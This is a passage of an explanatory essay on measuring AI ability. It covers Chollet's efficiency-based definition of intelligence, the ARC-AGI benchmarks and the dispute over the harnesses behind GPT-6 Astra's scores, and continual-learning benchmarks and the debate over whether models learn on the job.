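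For models that had also learned to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. Many of the models Burnell and colleagues studied had been trained this way, which may explain why they found such a weak link between language modelling and reasoning. In their data, instruction-trained models tended to reason better but predict text worse. Perplexity is therefore most informative before a developer adapts a model for users, when outsiders usually can't measure it. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its own unadapted models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

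A language milestone therefore proved more valuable than the argument would suggest, although, as with GLUE, its value lay in the method. It is unclear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompts. They may have taught it something new, or they may only have shown it which task from its training data the user wanted. Either way, the skill lasted only while the examples remained in the prompt.

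### Limits of the common factor

All the studies compare language models with one another. The models' developers mostly used the same method, training a neural network to predict text and then adapting it, but differed in how much computing power and data they used. Zhang and colleagues found that their main component rose with the amount of computing used in training, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters. Much of what the common factor measures may be the scale at which a model was trained.

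A correlation among AI systems built by the same method may not hold for systems built differently. Chess programs are missing from the data because they can't take tests such as law exams, and Epoch's requirement of four benchmark results excludes most other specialists. These specialised systems produce the clearest false passes. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects is missing too. The studies therefore test the objection on the systems that were already most likely to support it.

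A common factor can also hide the fact that every model lacks some ability. Factor analysis works on differences between scores, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing. If GPT-5's rivals shared its score of zero for long-term memory, researchers could add that test and still find a strong common factor.

Within these limits, the objection is largely right. Among current language models, a high score on a new benchmark is decent evidence of skill in other text-based domains if the developer hasn't prepared specifically for that benchmark. In that case, false passes are less common than the history of chess suggests. The objection is much weaker evidence that missed progress is rare, because the pattern doesn't cover low scores from unfamiliar kinds of systems.

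Even a perfect common factor in skill would not measure learning efficiency. Ilić and Gignac accept that the common factor they found may reflect achievement rather than intelligence. A model with a larger memory could score higher on every exam just because it had retained more of the books the exams draw on. Ilić and Gignac mention a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued after Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, in which experts would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer. At the easier level, the computer's developers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the harder level, the computer would have to organise the information itself, and Detterman would accept that it was intelligent only if it succeeded at this level.

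Giving every model the same extra training before the test comes closer to measuring learning, but Zhang and colleagues rank models by their final scores rather than by how much they improved. A model that improves from 30 to 70 would therefore rank level with one that improves from 65 to 70, although it gained eight times as much from the same examples. Some of the larger gain may have been easy, such as learning the format of the answers, and the model that started at 65 may have had less left to learn.

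## Chollet's measure of intelligence and the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Two systems can reach the same score after very different amounts of learning, so some researchers have tried to measure the learning itself. The best-known attempt is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which François Chollet wrote while working at Google. It argues that developers can give a system any level of skill if nobody limits the knowledge they build into it or the data they train it on. A chess program's rating, for example, may come from its programmers' knowledge of chess or from millions of practice games.

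Like Wang, who contrasted skill with the rate at which it grows, Chollet thinks a high score is good evidence of an ability to learn in a person but not in a program. He concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning skills across a broad range of other tasks. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who wrote it. He therefore thinks AI researchers confuse the process of intelligence with its product when they complain, as they long have, that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something.

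### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks on which someone compares systems. Chollet recommends tasks that people can learn, because he rejects the idea of one absolute scale for every conceivable task.
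- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations a system meets in training, together with its responses and the feedback it gets. p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum Σ includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there half the time loses about half its score.
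- G is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high if the solution differs greatly from anything the system could derive from its starting knowledge and the simplest behaviour that worked in training.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already has at the start.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant and new information the system receives in training. Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing, but repeating something it failed to absorb does.

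Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a program that learns to label points on a line. Its training data are two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test point is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

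The formula distinguishes between systems that a test of skill would rank equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three systems reach the same skill on one task. Two of them start with 20% of the solution, and each training step contains 8% of it. The fast learner picks up everything in each step and needs 10 steps, so its experience is 0.8. The slow learner needs 100 steps, and all of them count because it repeatedly fails to pick up what they contain, so its experience is 8. The third system's developers wrote the whole solution into it.

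| System | Generalisation difficulty (G) | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Program with a built-in solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one. The program with the built-in solution scores zero, however well it performs, because it had nothing to generalise.

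The formula could also help resolve the argument over LeCun's teenage driver. Its denominator adds priors and experience together, so the driver's 17 years of learning about roads and objects count whether one calls them background knowledge or practice. The text a language model trains on also counts. Only relevant knowledge is included, though, so knowing French would barely lower a learner driver's score.

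### Why nobody can compute it

Chollet measures solutions, priors and experience by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million random coin flips need one about as long as the list of flips. No general method can find this length, because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever stop. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true length.

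Gurevich also points out that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This is usually harmless, because switching languages changes the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two lengths, which such a change can greatly alter. If the lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both, it is almost 1, so a trivial task is rated close to the maximum difficulty. Only a contrived language would do this, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on a language with little built-in information. He also doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on the mathematics. He doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

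Even with an agreed language, a tester would need to know the shortest solution to every task and everything relevant in the system's training data. Chollet considers it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

In 2021, researchers proposed the generalization index, or g-index, as a computable version of this efficiency. Each system writes its solutions as programs in the same language. The index compares these programs directly to estimate how well the system did and how far the tasks were from those it had trained on. This avoids the uncomputable lengths, but limits the test to tasks that suit the language.

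### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's substitute for the formula was a test that tries to keep priors and experience fixed and counts how many new tasks a system can solve. He published it with the 2019 paper as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule, apply it to another grid and draw the result at the right size. In one task, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Others involve completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the shape that appears most often. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

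The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after:

- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can go up, go down and differ in size.
- Space has basic geometry, such as inside and outside, distance and symmetry.

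The tasks therefore leave out language, pictures of real objects and even arrows, whose meaning people have to learn. Chollet admitted that psychologists haven't settled exactly what infants know, and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. In 2019, the claim that humans can solve all the tasks meant that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve every task, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

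### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019, Chollet thought that a fixed set of examples was too limiting. He suggested letting test-takers ask for more examples and measuring how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, follows a similar idea with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

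The designers wanted the games to differ from existing video games and from each other. As a check, they looked for a single program that could solve two of the games. If it was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check is a crude but workable version of Chollet's idea that two tasks are close if the solution to one helps with the other. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

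Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 on this rule. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but its estimate fits better with the selection rule, since a game could be kept even if eight of its ten testers failed to finish it.

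The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and an AI system takes a actions, the system earns

(h / a)²

for that level. The baseline is the median among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%, at which point the testers stop the run. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, they are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and fails the others gets 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

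A model that matched people on the tutorial level of every game and got no further would score about 7%, so a score of 7.8% doesn't mean that a model solved 7.8% of the games. The models that scored below 1% in March 2026 must have failed most of the tutorials or completed them very inefficiently.

### The scores so far

The competition results and the ARC-AGI-3 launch score in this table come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The July 2026 scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

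| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, searching through combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Prize-winning competition entry, with further training during the test | 53.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | AI systems at release | Near zero |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
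| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The launch score on ARC-AGI-3 has changed slightly since it was first published. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best model at release was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, while Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of the ten players. The foundation later switched to the median, which is easier to match.

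AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. AI systems may be improving faster at new tasks, or developers may be getting quicker at preparing for this family of tests.

### Two harnesses

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games because the runs used different harnesses, the software that manages a model's input and memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

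The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also could no longer see its oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 got that score on the harder private games.

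In the same article, Chollet rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

He has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. When researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6, the model's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached that score in the company's own harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that Opus 5 cleared every level with an Nvidia harness. Neither result shows much about learning unless the harness also works on games its builders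 have never seen.

Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW now points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, since both scores come from the Standard harness. It also objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. That objection is weaker, because any developer can switch on the same memory features, which contain no advice about the games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played, since a person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers what they were thinking one move ago.

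Memory also made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Sol's score in July was therefore low partly because the benchmark missed progress. It was supposed to measure learning, but after every move it erased some of what the model had worked out.

### Computation, practice or real learning

The rise in scores could reflect heavy computation on each task, training aimed at this kind of puzzle, or a real gain in handling new situations.

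Computation is the least convincing of these explanations. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra is therefore far more expensive than a person, and a measure of efficiency based on cost would rank it lower. But running the best models through ARC-AGI-3 already cost tens of thousands of dollars when they scored below 1%. With the Standard harness, Astra's highest score also cost the least. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning effort, and 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning effort. Alberto describes GPT-5.6's cost per task on the older benchmarks as negligible, although the model scores above 90% on both. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost to expose systems that succeed only by spending heavily.

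There is better evidence that training aimed at the puzzles can raise scores. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers should not be able to achieve a high score by generating unlimited training data. The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 used artificial training data, along with further training during the test, and reached 24% with a model of only four billion parameters. ARC Prize gives its cost as 20 cents a task. The winner was a small, specialised system, so developers can produce at least some skill at these puzzles through targeted training.

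The foundation believes that large models have benefited from similar training, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

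ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and considers it plausible that the company trained the model on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on the benchmark. The model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of Witness games with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

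Astra's other results are also less impressive than its ARC-AGI-3 score. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so the old one may have been too easy to show an improvement. The index also mostly measures present skill, and a better learner may not score higher on it at first.

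One reason to think the gain is real is that language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for its first five years, even as they grew enormously and improved on most other benchmarks. Scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change, which later made AI programming agents much more useful. The foundation is judging its own test, but the order of events supports its claim.

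On ARC-AGI-3, the private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so memorising the public games would help a model little. Astra's notes show it working out rules and recording them in its own compact shorthand. With the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved.

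Playing a new game in few actions doesn't prove that a system learns efficiently. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But in Chollet's formula, the number of actions is a rough measure of experience, and the denominator also includes priors. A model that has practised on a million similar games would need few actions in a new one. Human testers had prior knowledge too, since many had presumably played video games, but far less than a model can get from games a developer generates.

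Astra has probably improved in both ways. It does much better than its predecessors on games it hasn't seen, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice on related games contributed to that. Testing it on very different, unfamiliar tasks, as Ning began to do with Opus 5, would reveal more than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

### One class of puzzle

All three versions of ARC-AGI use coloured grids with exact rules, so critics can object that the benchmarks measure only an aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet recognised this risk when he introduced ARC in 2019. He predicted that a system with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and compared it with the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

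Models have now nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1, and the prediction has come only partly true. The foundation reported in spring 2026 that reasoning models had real success in programming, but worked well only in fields they knew enough about and where they could check their answers exactly. It also said that models with high scores on the first two benchmarks did not have the generality Chollet had hoped for.

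Chollet and his colleagues reply that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which by definition changes as AI improves. When systems close one gap, the designers look for another. With this reply, they largely concede the objection for any single version. ARC-AGI is useful for finding out what current systems can't do, but no score on it could show that AGI had arrived. The series as a whole could provide such evidence only if its designers kept looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI and stopped finding any, and even that might only mean they had run out of ideas.

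ARC Prize described Astra's result as a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence for that claim yet. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also don't test whether a system keeps learning over many sessions.

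*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine claims that AGI had arrived, and found no support for them under definitions based on acquiring skill. It cited 24% as the best competition result on ARC-AGI-2. That evidence is now out of date, but Chollet's definition still requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. 135 games are a small sample of those skills.

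The next version may be harder to interpret. Earlier versions were informative because a low score meant that a machine had failed at something ordinary people do easily. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Most people would find such tasks difficult too, so a low score would no longer have that meaning.

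## Measuring improvement with experience

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system works out a short game, but a system that does this well might be no better at a job after a month than on its first day. To find out, a tester has to give it related tasks over many sessions, let it keep what it learns, and score every session. Plotting the scores against experience gives a learning curve. Researchers call improvement through use after deployment *continual learning*.

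A tester can measure several quantities this way:

- First score: how well the system does before it has any experience with the task. An ordinary benchmark records only this.
- Gain per session: how much the score rises from one session to the next.
- Ceiling: the level at which the score stops rising. A tester who stops early won't see it.
- Retention: how much of an older skill survives later learning. If a system scores 80 at bookkeeping, spends a month on tax law and then scores 60 at bookkeeping, it has kept 75% of its score.
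- Transfer: how much earlier learning helps with a new skill. If the experienced system starts tax law at 50 and a fresh copy starts at 35, transfer is worth 15 points.

Neural networks have long had trouble retaining what they learned, because training on a new task can overwrite it. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers focused too much on this problem, which is much smaller in large language models. Developers train these models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the previous one. He considers their main weakness to be transfer, where learning one thing helps with another. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her grasp of the old ones. Language models have practised a vast number of tasks but don't learn an entirely new field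 as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

One higher score after a system has used its memory isn't enough to show continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking that the gain lasts after a delay and other work, that the system can revise what it learned when the facts change, and that the learning carries over to new tasks. Testers also have to rule out simpler causes of the gain, such as a longer prompt or more computation.

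### How the summary decides the winner

In this invented example, system P scores 70 in its first session and gains 2 points in each later one. System Q starts at 30 and gains 12 points a session until it reaches its ceiling of 90. The gains per session are constant, unlike those on the exponential curve in the earlier example.

| Summary | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 70 | 30 |
| Average over ten sessions | 79 | 72 |
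| Score in session 10 | 88 | 90 |
| Gain from session 1 to session 10 | 18 | 60 |
| Share of the gap between first score and 100 closed by session 10 | 60% | 86% |
| First session with a score of at least 75 | 4 | 5 |
| First session with a score of at least 85 | 9 | 6 |

If a tester publishes only one of these numbers, the choice of number determines which system looks better. The first score matters most to someone who needs the system for one afternoon, and the average matters most to someone who will use it for ten sessions and values them equally. Someone who plans to keep it for years should care about the later scores, but which system leads on those depends on when the tester stops. The two systems tie at 78 in session 5, and Q leads from session 6 to session 10. If P keeps gaining 2 points a session, it ties Q in session 11 and leads from session 12, because Q can't go above 90.

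If a milestone of 85 were tested only once, at the start, both systems would fail and P would look much closer to passing, even though Q would reach 85 three sessions before P. Publishing the whole curve avoids this mistake, but a buyer or forecaster would still have to decide which part of the curve matters.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether language models improve over a sequence of related tasks. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover from feedback and reuse, but is unlikely to know from training. Stringing together questions from existing benchmarks would not have worked, because solving one math contest problem, for example, rarely helps with the next.

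In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices appear in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. It scores 20% on a question if it uses 12 queries and 80% if it uses 3. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, so some of what the system has learned is now wrong.

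The other five sequences involve working in an unfamiliar codebase, forecasting sales, analysing disease studies, playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits, and mapping radio channels. The radio task has 90 scans, and transmitters fall silent for long periods, so a system has to remember the ones it can't currently detect.

Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, compares ordinary benchmarking to making a person forget everything before each new task. He also warns that a strong model can earn the highest total score without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every problem. They calculated

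normalised gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If P and Q would still score 70 and 30, their first scores, with their memories wiped, P's normalised gain is (79 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 30%, and Q's is (72 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 60%. The benchmark also reports a normalised reward, which is calculated the same way but uses GPT-5.4's score without memory as the baseline for every system. If that baseline were 70, P's reward would be 30% and Q's only 7%. The two measures rank P and Q differently, so it is sensible for Asawa and his colleagues to publish both.

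They tested five models with several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the full history of earlier problems in the prompt. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, summarises the history as it grows. The table shows 8 of the 12 combinations.

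| Model and memory | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
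| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system closed about a quarter of the gap between its score without memory and the maximum. Even an expert has to use some queries to explore a new database, so nobody could reach the maximum on every question, and the result doesn't mean the system learned a quarter as well as a person would. Gemini's negative reward means that, on average, it did worse with memory than GPT-5.4 did without it.

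Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their evidence is mixed. With GPT-5.4, the full history and Mem0 produced almost the same gain, and the margins of error were wide. ACE did clearly worse on average and cost more than three times as much as the full history.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio mapping but barely improved at poker, programming or the disease studies. In the database task, much of its gain came from a drop to zero in the runs without memory, rather than from steady improvement in the runs with memory.

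Asawa describes two typical failures. In the sales task, a model learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it too far, and then returned to the original forecast instead of trying a value in between. In the disease studies, a system with a notepad dismissed useful definitions as belonging to a different study. The model failed to retain an old lesson, while the system with the notepad failed to accept a new one, so a developer can't tell from a single gain figure which problem to fix.

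### Longer sequences of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles with 120 tasks, each divided into five levels. A system must pass each level to unlock the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The system first identifies which later bug fixes matter to the team. It then tests a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, reviews the chip's security and writes a notice for customers, reusing earlier results along the way.

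The exam's results cover 17 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run that allowed a second attempt after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

These results don't isolate learning. A second attempt can raise a score even if the system remembers nothing afterwards, and the creators acknowledge that measuring what systems carry from one task to another would require a comparison with systems whose memory is reset before each task. The drop across levels doesn't show whether systems learn either. With two attempts, the median system passed 62.5% of first levels and finished 8.3% of tasks. A system that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each of the five levels would finish about 9.5% of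 tasks (0.625⁵ ≈ 0.095).

A better measure is how often a system passes the levels it reaches. In the run with two attempts, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth levels it unlocked. Later levels have longer lists of requirements, so a steady pass rate could be a sign of learning. But the tasks that remain by the fifth level are probably the ones that suited Opus 5 from the start. The exam shows that long chains of professional work are still hard for these systems, but it doesn't measure how much they learn from doing that work.

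*Continual Learning Exam* mentions several related benchmarks. In SkillFlow, agents start without stored skills and build them up from task to task. In StuLife, an agent goes through a simulated university education.

### Whether current models learn on the job

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that this missing ability is the main reason companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked, but the models could not improve this way.

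Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. He found that a model picked up his style after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

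If Patel is right, skill milestones might not give enough warning, because a model could become much more valuable without scoring higher on its first attempt. Copies of one model could also work in every profession and pool what they learned. Patel doesn't expect this to come as a surprise, though, because companies have an incentive to release early, flawed versions. The systems in Continual Learning Bench may be such versions, since they improve with experience but far less than the tasks allow.

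Other critics say that current AI has only "frozen skills", which fail when the world changes. Their main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. The human figure is a deliberate overestimate, and it includes everything a player learned in childhood, though not what evolution built into the brain.

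AlphaStar also stopped learning after DeepMind trained it, while its opponents kept learning. Some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the highest league has only about 200 players in each region, so its opponents played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The critics expect AlphaStar to have the advantage in a best-of-five match but a person to have it over 100 games in a month, so the length of the test could decide the winner, as with P and Q.

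A program that began with no knowledge beyond one game is weak evidence about language models, which start with knowledge of many fields. The critics also claimed in 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. Lampinen writes that models have recently appeared to reach new insights, but he doesn't think this necessarily requires continual learning.

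### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes thinks that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. Suppose that a network learns an Atari game by trial and error, as training adjusts its weights over a million rounds. Developers train a second network to imitate the whole record, from beginner to expert, and then freeze its weights. To imitate the learner properly, the second network would have to reproduce the effects of a million rounds of changes to the first network's weights without changing its own. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice for a language model, whose weights also stay fixed while people use it.

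Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in the books would explain one unfamiliar concept in terms of another, and the model can take only a fixed number of steps before producing the next piece of text. A student would be equally lost at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and after a few weeks the same sentences would make sense.

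Byrnes's opponents reply that a model can write notes. Each conclusion becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so it can reason for far more steps than it could in one pass. Byrnes answers that the model has to understand the notes from scratch each time, as it would a textbook. One response is that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, could teach a model to write explanations it can absorb quickly. Another is that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because models already know most of the relevant fields.

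Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but he also suggests an easier one. Researchers could record a learning program, stop the recording well before the program plays its best, and train an imitator on that record. If the imitator kept improving beyond anything in the record, it would have learned how to learn. Improving faster than the original program wouldn't show this, since someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent may need only two, because the friend has already found the opponent's weak point.

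### Notes, long contexts and retraining

Even if Byrnes is right about imitation, developers can update a model's weights by other means. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the field as shifting its focus from the model's weights to the whole system, including its memory and its library of skills. By that standard, a model with fixed weights and a growing set of notes can be a continual learner. A company that retrains its models on user feedback also has a product that learns, though slowly and in large steps.

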